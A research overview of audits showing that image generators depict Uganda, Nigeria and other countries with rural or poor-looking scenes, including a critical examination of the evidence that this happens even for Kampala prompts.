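# Why image generators show rural and low-income scenes for some countries, even when the prompt names the capital

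## How does an image generator decide what a place looks like?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a house in Egypt" doesn't specify how rich the owners are, what the walls are made of, or whether the house is on a city street or beside a field. The picture has to show all of this, so the model fills it in. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of this form to study how such models depict 16 countries. One model it tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5, gave 99% of its Egyptian houses stone walls and 88% of its British houses brick walls, though the prompts mentioned no material.

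When a prompt doesn't specify wealth or setting, models fill them in, and for some countries they tend to add villages, dirt roads and poverty. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) reported in *Back to the Communities* that Ugandan raters saw this even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Most of the systematic evidence concerns whole countries rather than capitals. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

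Researchers call a prompt "underspecified" when it leaves open what the picture should show. Some underspecified prompts are ambiguous. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example of "a painting of a horse", which could mean a picture in a painterly style or a scene that contains a framed painting. Other prompts, such as "a house in Egypt", have only one sensible meaning, but thousands of very different pictures would satisfy them. This second kind is the one that matters for the depiction of places.

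### From prompt to picture

In current products, the user's words may pass through another system before they reach the image model. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, developers can either send the prompt directly to the image model or have a language model handle the conversation and call the image model as a tool.

When a user requests an image in a chat, a language model usually rewrites the prompt before image generation starts. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the original was unclear about which animal wore it. It also makes both animals cute and friendly and adds a heartwarming style, though the user hadn't asked for any particular mood. Developers can read the revised prompt in the returned data, but chat users may never see it.

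Google's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool, which is on by default for several versions of the Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 models. In its example, the tool rewrites a single request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh, in two ways. One rewrite specifies a tuxedo and the other a black suit, and each produces a separate image.

When a prompt gives little more than a place name, the language model that rewrites it can determine much of what the image shows. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) records how OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrote the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna". In one session, it asked the image model for a picturesque view with St. Stephen's Cathedral, the State Opera, baroque buildings, trams and crowded streets. The picture showed the cathedral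 and the opera house together, from a viewpoint that does not exist in the city. Such rewriting could in principle strengthen or weaken a tendency to show rural scenes for a place such as Kampala.

Next, a neural network encodes the text, converting the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. The image generator receives "Uganda" and "Kampala" only in this form, along with whatever associations the training data gave those names. The basic process uses no map or table of which places are urban. Some products can look things up. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* guide, which covers the Gemini image models, describes an option to use Google Search, but a plain request for a picture doesn't necessarily use it.

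A diffusion model starts with random noise. The network uses the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the noise to remove, removes some of it, and repeats until a clear picture remains. Its developers trained it to do this by adding noise to a very large number of captioned images and having the network learn to remove it. When the prompt doesn't specify a feature, the network fills it in based on what usually accompanied similar words in training. A setting called guidance pushes the output closer to the prompt but usually reduces variety.

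Some current systems work differently. Kiden and colleagues trace the development of image generators from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, to diffusion and autoregressive methods. An autoregressive model builds an image in pieces, predicting each from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model adds one word after another. Products also differ in how closely they join language and image. Google describes image generation as native to Gemini, and its guide *Image generation with Gemini* mentions a "Thinking" process in one version that refines the composition before generation. These differences probably matter less for how places are depicted than the fact that all these methods learn from existing pictures and involve chance.

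Finally, the product delivers the image, in Google's case with an invisible watermark called SynthID. A viewer can't tell from the finished picture which step introduced a thatched roof. The language model may have written it into the revised prompt, or the image model may have added it without it being in the prompt. For *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues generated images with four openly available diffusion models from short fixed prompts, so their results describe the image models. Kiden and colleagues show images from Gemini, a finished product, so any step could be responsible for what appears in them.

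### One prompt, many pictures

Because generation involves chance, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. What a prompt fixes is a probability distribution over images, in which some pictures are likely and others rare. Where a product revises prompts, chance enters twice:

P(image | prompt) = Σ P(revision | prompt) × P(image | revision)

The sum covers all the revisions the language model might write. If the language model makes no revision, only the image model's own variation remains.

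A default depiction is what a model tends to show for features that the prompt leaves open. One image of a mud-walled house in Uganda shows only that the model can produce such an image. Showing that the model defaults to mud walls requires checking how often they appear across many images.

The Vienna experiment shows the difference clearly, though Vienna is a rich and heavily photographed capital. Liu and colleagues ran the same request 30 times on each model and recorded the main landmark in every image. With GPT Image 1, which OpenAI shut down in October 2026, it was St. Stephen's Cathedral in 29 of the 30 images (97%). With the older DALL·E 2, the Hofburg Palace appeared in only one image (3%). A user who received that image would have been misled about how DALL·E 2 usually depicts Vienna.

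Small samples mislead in the other direction too. If a model puts a dirt road in half of its pictures for a prompt, three pictures in a row will all show one an eighth of the time, and a user who gets those three will reasonably suspect that the model shows nothing else. With 30 images, the margin of error around a true share of one half is roughly 18 percentage points either way. It falls to about 6 with 250 images, the number that Basu and colleagues generated in *GeoDiv* for each combination of object, country and model. Kiden and colleagues generated three images per prompt and 39 per country. Aware of this problem, they compared ranges of images and variations on a prompt. Their study is much better evidence of how residents judge the pictures than of how often a given feature occurs.

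### Prompts with no place, a country or a city

The less precisely a prompt names a place, the more the model has to fill in. A prompt that names no place, such as "a house", leaves even the country unspecified. In workshops held by Kiden and colleagues, participants noticed that a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs.

A country-level prompt, such as "a house in Uganda", names a country but no place within it. It rules out houses that exist only elsewhere, but leaves open the region, the owner's income and whether the house is in a town or the countryside. A picture of a village house in Uganda is therefore correct, and any complaint has to be about the proportions across many pictures.

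A city-level prompt, such as "a house in Kampala", narrows the setting but leaves income, district and building style open. The wording also matters. "An image of Vienna" makes the city the subject and is likely to produce a landmark, whereas "a person in Vienna" uses the city only as a location. Kiden and colleagues used the second form to compare prompts naming a city with prompts naming its country.

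*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) compared prompts that name no place with prompts that name a country. In the study, 540 people in 27 countries rated, from 1 to 5, how well generated images reflected their surroundings. The images came from DALL·E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion, and showed ten common things, including houses, roads, kitchens and cities. When the prompt named no place, the average rating was 2.39, with country averages ranging from 1.94 in Greece to 3.35 in the United States. When the prompt named the participant's country, the average rose to 3.49.

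Adding a place name does change the picture, mostly for the better according to these ratings. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the country-level prompts also contained the word "typical", unlike the prompts without a place. That word may well invite a stereotype. South Africa was the only African country in the sample, so the result gives little guidance on Uganda or Nigeria.

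Some prompts name the setting. In one workshop, Kiden and colleagues prompted for children using technology, then African children, then children in a Congolese village. Rural surroundings in the last picture come from the prompt rather than the generator's default.

### Telling rural from low-income

People take a great deal from the background of a picture. In the user study *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants treated settings, props and surrounding objects as important carriers of stereotypes, alongside clothing and facial expression. For pictures of places, the cues that matter most are these:

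| Part of the image | Suggests "rural" | Suggests "low-income" |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Thatched roof, house standing alone | Decay, disrepair, missing parts |
| Ground and roads | Dirt or gravel road, bare earth, grass | Broken paving, rubbish, neglected drains |
| Surroundings | Fields, open land, few other buildings | Makeshift or patchy construction, few signs of trade |
| People and objects | Livestock, farm tools | Worn clothing, old and damaged belongings |

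Everyday descriptions of these images often confuse rural scenes with low-income ones. Crowded informal settlements are urban, and a thatched cottage in the south of England may be an expensive home. Some cues are also ambiguous. Unpaved streets are common in the outer districts of many fast-growing cities, so a dirt road alone is weak evidence that a scene is rural.

*GeoDiv* provides country-level evidence that, in generated images too, how wealthy a place looks does not always match how urban it looks. Basu and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, to score the affluence of each image from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxurious). The model also answered separate questions about the background, including the type of road and how densely built the area looked.

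An auditor cannot assume that poor-looking images show the countryside or that rich-looking ones show a city. India was among the three countries with the poorest-looking images, which together averaged 2.31 for affluence, yet 57% of the Indian images had dense buildings in the background. The United Arab Emirates was among the three richest-looking countries, which together averaged 3.53, but only 17% of its images had dense buildings.

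Even *GeoDiv* does not fully separate affluence from urban or rural setting. Its definition of the lowest affluence score mentions dirt, and that of the second highest mentions professional storefronts, so the scale somewhat favours towns. The vision-language model gave a generated image of a Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground 1 for affluence, but 4 out of 5 on a separate scale for the object's physical condition. The mud may have lowered the affluence score, though it is as much a sign of the countryside as of poverty. The automatic affluence scores generally agreed fairly well with those of human raters from the countries shown (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but the researchers could not recruit raters in Nigeria, so this check does not cover the Nigerian images.

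The distinction between rural and low-income scenes matters most when the prompt names a city. "A house in Kampala" makes it fairly clear that the surroundings should be urban, so a grass-thatched hut among fields is a poor match. But the prompt gives almost no information about income, because Kampala has both poor and wealthy districts. A run-down house on a crowded street is therefore a reasonable result, and would suggest a skewed default only if such houses appeared in most of a large set of images.

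## What happened when people asked for images of Kampala?

The report that an image generator produced rural scenes for Kampala comes from a single study, a preprint by Kiden and colleagues published on 31 October 2025. The study was part of CulturAI, a year-long project at three British universities on how to judge the way generated images portray cultures. The project did not focus on capital cities. A few Ugandans made the observation while looking through a set of images, most of them generated from country-level prompts.

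### The six-step method

The researchers first planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, such as hairstyles, buildings and festivals. In March and April 2025 they discussed the list with 34 people in three online workshops. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, because the right answer depends on the community and what the picture is for. A participant from Portugal said it was better to "go back to the communities", a phrase that the paper's title echoes.

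Kiden and colleagues dropped the benchmark and developed a procedure with six steps:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about their age group and their membership of the culture.
2. The evaluators fix the exact wording of the prompts, with a blank for the place or culture.
3. Before generating any images, each evaluator writes down what a good picture should and should not include.
4. They generate at least three images from each prompt.
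5. They judge every image against the expectations from step 3 and record ratings and comments in a spreadsheet. Other people from the same culture do the same.
6. The group discusses the images as a whole.

Step 3 is a useful safeguard because a rater who wrote "modern buildings" before seeing a picture of Kampala has stronger grounds for complaint than one who thinks of them only afterwards. The paper's account of the Kampala images doesn't quote what the Ugandan raters wrote beforehand.

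The team applied the procedure to Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Team members from these countries rated the images of their own culture, then recruited outside evaluators by convenience, which usually means choosing people who are easy to reach. There were 16 outside evaluators, 13 women and 3 men, aged 21 to 57. Each of the eight countries had at least two, so each must have had exactly two. The Ugandan results therefore reflect the views of about three people, one of them a member of the research team.

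### Three images of Kampala

The images came from Google's Gemini app, which the researchers had chosen for the workshops because it generated images without a paid subscription. They wrote all the prompts in English. Thirteen prompts, repeated three times for eight countries, gave 312 images, or 39 per country. The appendix lists the wording, and for Uganda it works out as follows:

| What the prompt names | What it asks for | Images |
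|---|---|---|
| A city, town or village | A person | 3 |
| The country | A person; a typical school; a landmark; popular transportation; a birthday party; a traditional celebration; traditional medical practice; a young person greeting an old person | 24 |
| The nationality or culture | A typical family; a breakfast; a local product; a mythical figure | 12 |

Only one of the 13 prompts includes a place smaller than a country: "Generate an image of a person in Kampala". If the team followed its plan, the study contains three images of Kampala. The prompt was for a person, not a street or a house, so the city could appear only in the background.

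Some of the other prompts suggest the past. Two contain "typical" and two contain "traditional". A model with no rural default might still set traditional medical practice in a village. A rater looking at all 39 images together would then see more villages than neutral prompts would have produced.

### How the raters scored the images

The raters used five-point scales to score how well each image matched the prompt, reflected real life and fit together logically. They also noted any stereotypes or demeaning connotations, which the researchers counted as present or absent, and rated their own satisfaction and emotional reaction. The researchers did not ask them whether the scene was urban or rural, or how wealthy it looked.

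Across all eight countries, the raters found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and demeaning connotations in about half of those. Images of birthday parties had the highest rates of both, partly because Gemini added leprechaun hats and shamrocks to Irish birthdays. Only 15% of the breakfast images were demeaning.

Uganda had the highest share of demeaning images, at 60%. Only 3 of its 39 images were of Kampala, so this result is almost entirely about the country as a whole. Depending on how the raters judged those three, the share among the other 36 was between about 57% and 65%.

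The 60% also doesn't measure how many images looked rural. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every image of Switzerland, including mountains and natural landscapes in some, but found nothing demeaning in any of them. They recognised the images as the way Switzerland promotes itself to tourists. The Ugandan raters also objected to things other than the setting. One found the *kitenge*, a printed African fabric, "overly exaggerated", and the group reacted badly to the breakfasts.

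Only 3% of Gemini's images for Nigeria were rated demeaning, a far smaller share than for Uganda, but differences between the raters may account for much of the gap. The Nigerian group had two men and one woman, who was the only one of the three still living in Nigeria. She found some images demeaning that the men did not. She gave one picture of "a person in Nigeria" a satisfaction score of 2 out of 5, while one of the men gave it 5. Kiden and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

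The researchers also measured how far raters from the same country agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that chance would produce, and negative for anything worse. By the usual convention, values below about 0.67 are too low for firm conclusions. No group's average reached that level:

| Group | Average agreement | Agreement on "demeaning" |
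|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Nigeria | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Switzerland | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 0.01 | −0.22 |

The Ugandan raters' alpha of 0.09 means their agreement was close to chance. Two raters who each answered "yes" at random 60% of the time would disagree about 48% of the time, and an alpha of 0.09 implies that the Ugandan raters disagreed about 44% of the time. Perhaps one of them was much stricter than the others, or perhaps they objected to different pictures. Either way, the 60% is an average of differing opinions and doesn't mean that the group jointly rejected 60% of the images.

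Agreement was a little higher on whether an image responded to its prompt (0.24) and on whether its elements fitted together (0.36). The question about the prompt is the one on the form closest to the Kampala complaint, but the paper discusses scores by country and theme and gives none for Kampala alone.

### What the raters said about Kampala

Even when the prompt named Kampala, the images showed only rural parts of Uganda and people of lower socio-economic background, according to Kiden and colleagues. They give this as part of the reason for Uganda's high demeaning score. One Ugandan evaluator objected that houses need not be shown as thatched huts in 2025. Another feared that such pictures would put off visitors.

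The paper illustrates the remark about huts with two images but doesn't give their prompts. According to the caption, the huts did not match the other things in the pictures. The prompts may have named Kampala, or they may have been among the 12 that named only Uganda or its people, in which case a thatched hut would not contradict them.

The evidence for the capital is therefore a sentence or two in a summary of a small group's discussion. A team member summarized each discussion by picking out the most salient points. The paper doesn't report how many of the Kampala images looked rural. The team tested both "person in <city>" and "person in <country>" prompts, but the paper doesn't compare the Kampala images with the Uganda ones, so readers can't tell whether adding the city's name changed the pictures slightly or not at all.

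The word "only" is probably not meant literally either. An image of a plate of food or a mythical figure may not show a settlement at all, so the phrase seems more like an overall impression than a count. It also combines rural settings with low incomes, but only a rural setting conflicts with a prompt that names Kampala.

People who know Uganda looked at three images that a widely used product had generated for a prompt asking for Kampala, and they saw rural scenes. The images show that this can happen, but three are too few to show how often.

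The same team repeated the claim a month later in a submission to a United Nations body. Reyes-Cruz, Kiden and colleagues (2025), in *Response to call for input for EMRTD Study*, described "extremely rural landscapes even when prompted for urban settings". This wording sounds broader than the original claim, since only one prompt on the published list could name an urban place. The submission cites the earlier study and adds no new images or counts, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

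The submission also exaggerates another example. It says workshop participants noticed that children in sub-Saharan Africa often appeared in rural settings. In the original paper, the contrast was between Western children in museum-like surroundings and African children in schools, and one of the prompts had explicitly asked for a Congolese village.

### Other cities and towns in the study

The Kampala prompt had a version for each of the other countries. The paper describes the results for two of them, and the raters did not complain of a rural scene in either case.

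The South Korean prompt, "Generate an image of a person in Incheon Songdo", named a recently built business district on reclaimed land. The raters disagreed about the person's face. The youngest member of the group found one image demeaning because it repeated an ideal of "double eyelids", which she connected with discrimination over looks. The two outside evaluators, both aged 57, did not find it demeaning. The paper records no objection to the setting.

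The Mexican case is closer to Kampala. The raters there found the architecture the least accurate part of the images, because Gemini had used a Spanish colonial style that didn't belong to the town in the prompt. As in Kampala, the images seem to have shown a familiar idea of the whole country instead of the particular place, though the Mexican images showed a picturesque town and the Ugandan ones a village. If both cases have the same cause, the rural scenes for Kampala are one form of a more general weakness with the names of places within a country.

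That idea fits the evidence, but the evidence is limited to three images for each place, with no reported comparison with the country for either. The Pakistani raters made a related complaint, that the pictures of their country contained no contemporary architecture.

### Did the app reuse earlier images?

Late in the study, the researchers noticed that similar prompts entered within a short time gave suspiciously similar images, even in different browser windows and for different users. They suspected that the app was reusing intermediate results from recent requests, and pointed to context caching, a feature Google had introduced to Gemini on 8 May 2025.

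If they were right, the three repetitions of a prompt were not independent. Three near-copies of a picture give about as much information as one, so the 39 images for Uganda would amount to fewer than 39 independent samples.

Reuse could have carried features of the Uganda images into the Kampala images. The prompts "A person in Uganda" and "a person in Kampala" are similar and appear next to each other in the published list. If a rater entered them one after the other, the Kampala picture might have been partly based on the Uganda picture before it. That could produce a rural scene for the capital even if the underlying model would have drawn a city from the Kampala prompt alone. The paper doesn't give the order in which the team entered the prompts, so this is only a possibility.

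The researchers' explanation may also be wrong. Context caching normally saves computing time by storing the processed form of text a model has already read, which shouldn't by itself make new images resemble old ones. A model with a very strong default would also give different users similar pictures for similar prompts. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the product, and Kiden and colleagues say they could not confirm any mechanism.

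They also found that downloading an image sometimes changed details such as clothes and faces, perhaps because the app used a partly random process to enlarge it. The evaluators rated the downloaded versions. Changes of this size could affect a judgement about a face, as in the Songdo case, but they are unlikely to have changed a city scene into a village scene.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

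No revised version of the paper or repeat of the Kampala test appears to have been published. The University of Southampton's repository holds only the first version of the preprint. CulturAI's listed results include the preprint, the submission to the United Nations and a festival activity, and the university's page for the project now gives its status as "Not active".

Google released the first Nano Banana model in August 2025, a Pro version in November, and Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026). Nano Banana 2 replaced the first model in the Gemini app (Google, *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app*, 2026). Even if the team used the newest model available before its paper came out, users of the app now get a different one. The Kampala observation describes Gemini in 2025 and may not hold for current models.

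A repeat would take little effort. Applying the design that Liu and colleagues used for Vienna to the prompts "a person in Kampala" and "a person in Uganda" would supply the missing count and comparison.

Two other community studies from 2026 are related to this question but don't answer it. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, 19 people from five African communities evaluated AI-generated illustrated stories, 40 for each community. The communities were in Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Mozambique, not Uganda, and the study defined them by culture and language rather than by city.

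*Going PLACES* (2026) is closer in subject and much bigger. It trained residents of cities in the Global South to look for prompts that make image models fail, and collected more than 26,000 examples. It deliberately chose secondary cities, so the collection is a better guide to less prominent cities than to capitals. Because the participants were searching for failures, the number they found doesn't measure how often ordinary requests for a city go wrong.

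## How are countries shown when the prompt names only the country?

When a prompt names only a country, image generators have often made some countries look much poorer than others. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence about Kampala, but it concerns whole countries, so it can't show how the generators treat capitals.

The largest audit is *GeoDiv*, for which Basu and colleagues generated 160,000 images. They used four openly available models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. The prompts, such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria", covered 16 countries and ten kinds of object: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves.

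### Poverty, disrepair and dirt roads

Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence score of 2.31 out of 5. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, at 3.53. On this scale, 2 is "low affluence" (basic, ageing buildings and patchy development), 3 is "moderate" (clean and functional surroundings) and 4 is "high" (visible prosperity).

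Objects also looked more worn in images of the three poorest-looking countries, where their condition averaged 3.34 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for the three richest-looking countries.

The automatic scores ranked Indian and Colombian images by affluence in nearly the same order as raters from those countries did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88). Nigeria's place among the poorest was not checked against local raters in this way.

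The contrast is clearest in the road and ground surfaces. Across the four models, 77% of the car images for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. Most of the models showed only dirt or gravel in Nigerian backyards and only grass in American ones. Many roads in Nigeria are unpaved, and whether 77% is too high depends on where cars there are usually found. Still, paved roads are common in Nigerian cities, and they appeared in only a minority of the car images.

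The design of household objects also differs by country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated only multi-burner stoves for the United Kingdom and the United States, and only single-burner stoves for India, Nigeria and Egypt.

Some of the apparent poverty may arise because the Stable Diffusion models often put household objects outdoors, which may have little to do with the country named. Version 2.1 put 99% of cooking pots and 84% of stoves outside, compared with 4% and 7% in GeoDE, a collection of real photographs of everyday objects from around the world. FLUX.1 put only 12% of stoves outside. A stove on bare ground looks poor in any country, and stoves and cooking pots had the lowest affluence scores of the ten objects, averaging 2.50, compared with 3.34 for houses and backyards. Basu and colleagues report the outdoor shares for all countries combined, so the figures don't show whether the models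 put stoves outdoors more often for Nigeria than for Japan.

### Low variety everywhere

The models produced a narrow range of pictures for every country, rich or poor. Basu and colleagues measured this with diversity scores, which run from 0 (the answer to a question is the same for every image) to 1 (the images are spread evenly over all the answers). The appearance of objects scored 0.44 on average in the generated images, compared with 0.60 in the real photographs in GeoDE. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a house has a chimney, 0.44 corresponds to a split of about 88% to 12%, and 0.60 to about 82% to 18%. Backgrounds varied less, scoring 0.31 in the generated images and 0.42 in the real ones.

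The gap was larger for physical condition, meaning how worn or new the objects looked. The real photographs scored 0.61 for variety and the generated images 0.34. For affluence, the real photographs were only slightly more varied than the generated ones. A low affluence diversity score is therefore weak evidence against a model, because real photographs can score low too. Differences in average affluence between countries are better evidence of a skewed default.

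Wealthier countries did not get more varied pictures. When Basu and colleagues averaged all their diversity scores, Egypt ranked highest (0.41) and India lowest (0.34), with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States just above India. Backgrounds varied more for Nigeria (0.36) than for Italy (0.25). *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) also reports that open diffusion models give a narrow picture of the United States. Nigeria stands out because its default depiction is poorer and more worn, not because its pictures are unusually uniform.

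### Are newer models better?

FLUX.1 made almost everything look prosperous. Its images averaged 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for physical condition, while those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 2.41 and 3.23. The scores for houses in Nigeria show how far apart the models were:

| Model | Affluence | Physical condition | What the sample images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | Poor, badly maintained houses |
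| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 3.81 | Well-kept houses on bare earth |
| FLUX.1 | 4.15 | 4.99 | Polished houses in suburban surroundings |

Stable Diffusion 3 drew Nigerian houses in much better repair than version 2.1 did, but the houses looked only slightly richer. A newer model may draw cleaner lines and fewer broken shapes, which would raise the score for condition without changing what the model associates with Nigeria.

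The newer models in the table don't always make countries look less poor. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in October 2024, about three months after FLUX.1, but it showed the poor look far more strongly. Its average affluence was close to that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Differences in the two companies' training images, or in the visual style they aimed for, seem more likely to explain the gap than general technical progress.

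FLUX.1 also showed a narrow range of houses, though a different one from earlier models. It drew large, multi-storey houses with lawns and porches for Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and the United States alike. Its diversity score for physical condition was only 0.15, because nearly everything looked new. Overall diversity fell with each later version of Stable Diffusion that Basu and colleagues tested (0.43, 0.37 and 0.35), and was lowest in FLUX.1 (0.32).

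FLUX.1 retained some of the older associations. It usually put cars on paved ground, except in images of Nigeria and Egypt. Its shopfronts always had their lights on, except in Nigeria. An auditor who tested FLUX.1 only on houses would conclude that it made Nigeria look rich, while one who tested it only on cars might report that it still showed dirt roads there. Results for one kind of object are therefore a poor guide to how a model depicts a country in general.

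Small changes in wording can also affect the scenes. Basu and colleagues replaced "a photo of" with "an image of" for four countries, not including Nigeria. Stoves then appeared more often in clean, tidy kitchens, perhaps because "image" makes the prompt more like the captions of stock pictures. The word "photo" may therefore have contributed to the rougher scenes.

### Polished pictures can still be inaccurate

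A picture can look prosperous and still misrepresent a country. Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) tested this in *Culture in Action* with 576 social activities, such as weddings, greetings and meals, in 16 countries. Each prompt named an activity and a country, and six models produced more than 19,000 images.

For each prompt, language models listed what a correct picture might contain, including the clothing, objects, background and arrangement of people. A vision-language model then described the generated images. The score, from 0 to 1, rises when expected elements appear. It falls when unexpected ones appear or when stereotypical features are stronger than in real photographs from the web.

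| Model | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.61 | 0.57 |

All six models scored higher for the five countries of the Global North (the United States and four in western Europe) than for the 11 of the Global South, which included Nigeria and South Africa. Despite its polish, FLUX.1 scored no higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 for either group. Gemini scored highest for the Global South, but only as high as the two weakest models scored for the Global North. Better models produced better pictures of both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed almost the same.

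The gap is small, at 0.04 or 0.05, and scores vary within each group. The study counts China as part of the Global South, but China ranked among the best-depicted countries, while Nigeria, South Africa and India were usually in the lower half. The automatic scores agreed only moderately with human judgements of how faithful the images were (a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.58 between human raters). More importantly for this topic, the scores don't measure wealth or setting. For example, an image of a wedding in Lagos could lose points for the wrong clothes even if the scene looked urban and prosperous.

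Image generators can also confuse one country with another. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), Seo, Choi and colleagues tested five open models on China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Their examples include stereotyped wildlife scenes for Kenya and safari scenes for Nigeria, where safaris are far less typical. The researchers don't report how often such scenes appeared, so the examples show only that the models can produce them.

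Seo and colleagues measured how similar the images of different countries were, on a scale where 1 means two sets have the same mix of visual types. Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864, although they lie on opposite sides of the continent. This would fit the models using the same generic picture of Africa for both, but the score can't confirm that, because it doesn't identify what the images have in common, such as savannahs or markets. China and South Korea were even more alike, at 0.888.

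The most similar pair was the United States and prompts that named no country (0.892). Both leaned towards modern-looking images in all five models. The evidence that the African countries leaned towards traditional-looking images is weak. Kenya looked significantly more traditional than modern in only one model, and Nigeria in none. This weakens any claim that current open models always depict African countries as traditional, although an image of a modern building can still include a dirt road.

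Pictures of food show the same mixture of real differences and generic props. *The World Wide recipe* (2024) found that three models overused clay bowls for African dishes, whether or not the bowls suited them. Reviewers described 31.5% of the Nigerian dishes as disturbing, compared with 8.1% of the Kenyan and 4.6% of the South African ones. These percentages show that the same models can produce much worse results for one African country than another, but they don't measure how poor the pictures looked, because "disturbing" covers many kinds of fault.

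### Earlier findings, 2022 to 2024

Soon after image generators became widely available, researchers noticed that the images associated certain countries with poverty. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used an early Stable Diffusion model to generate images of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American man's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian and Iraqi men's cars were in bad condition. Prompts about men with their houses gave similar results.

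Bianchi and colleagues also tried to override the stereotype by asking for "an African man and his fancy house" and then for an African man and his mansion, but the model still drew a simple hut or a broken structure. When they asked for a wealthy African man, it put the man in a suit but barely changed the house. These results suggest that missing details in the prompt don't fully explain the poor scenes, since the model produced them even when the prompt described wealth.

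OpenAI's DALL·E drew plainer, more worn houses beside an African man than beside an American one. When the prompt put both men next to a house, the house was in good condition and looked American. The researchers chose these comparisons as examples, printed only a few images for each, and didn't count how often huts appeared.

In *ViSAGe* (2024), Jha and colleagues found that another explicit instruction failed. Images generated for "a rich Bangladeshi person" still resembled the stereotype of a poor Bangladeshi.

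In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion to generate 250 images for each everyday scene, first without naming a country and then for each of 12 countries. They then calculated how far the images for each country were from those generated without naming one. The images for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were usually the farthest away. For example, DALL·E 2's images of a shopping mall with no country named were close to its images of malls in China (a distance of 0.01) and the United States (0.06), but much farther from those of malls in Nigeria (0.26).

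A large distance means that the pictures look different, and the difference could be accurate. Naik and Nushi give one example in which the difference clearly involved poverty. Both models made an office in Ethiopia look poor, unlike the offices an image search returned for the same words.

In the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues, residents rated how well images matched their own surroundings. Naming the country raised the average rating more for DALL·E 2 (1.44 points) than for Stable Diffusion (0.75). In South Africa, the only African country in the survey, the gains were smaller, at 0.79 and 0.24.

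South African ratings had started above average, which left less room for improvement. The survey also had no question about why an image scored badly. A South African might have given a low rating because a house looked too poor, too rich or foreign. Adding a country name helped less in some places than in others, but the results can't establish whether a default towards poverty was the reason.

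Journalists reported the pattern too. In 2023, Victoria Turk investigated a popular commercial generator for the news outlet Rest of World in *Generative AI like Midjourney creates images full of stereotypes*. Basu and colleagues cite her investigation in *GeoDiv* as early evidence that images of some countries, such as India, overwhelmingly showed poverty or dilapidation.

### Do current commercial models show the same pattern?

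No published audit appears to have measured affluence or road surfaces by country in the commercial models that most people now use. The nearest evidence comes from Malakouti and colleagues, who tested six models, three of them commercial, but scored accuracy rather than wealth. They generated only one image per prompt with the commercial models because of the cost. Google has since replaced one of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana model), in its app.

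Newer audits have focused on how models depict people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that didn't specify a person's appearance. Both overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people. Commercial models of this generation therefore still had strong defaults, at least for people.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) covered more recent models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and found more social bias in storyboards and comics than in single photographs. This result concerns social bias rather than how countries are depicted, so it is a guess that the same holds for countries. If it does, audits based on single photos could understate the problem for someone illustrating a story.

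Results from the open models do not reliably predict how a commercial product behaves. Even FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which came out within months of each other, gave very different results for similar prompts. The Nigerian raters in Kiden and colleagues' study found very few of Gemini's images of their country demeaning, although Nigeria was among the poorest-looking countries in *GeoDiv*. The group of raters was tiny, but their judgments are a reason not to assume that every model shows Nigeria the same way.

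### Has anyone measured whether the scenes are rural?

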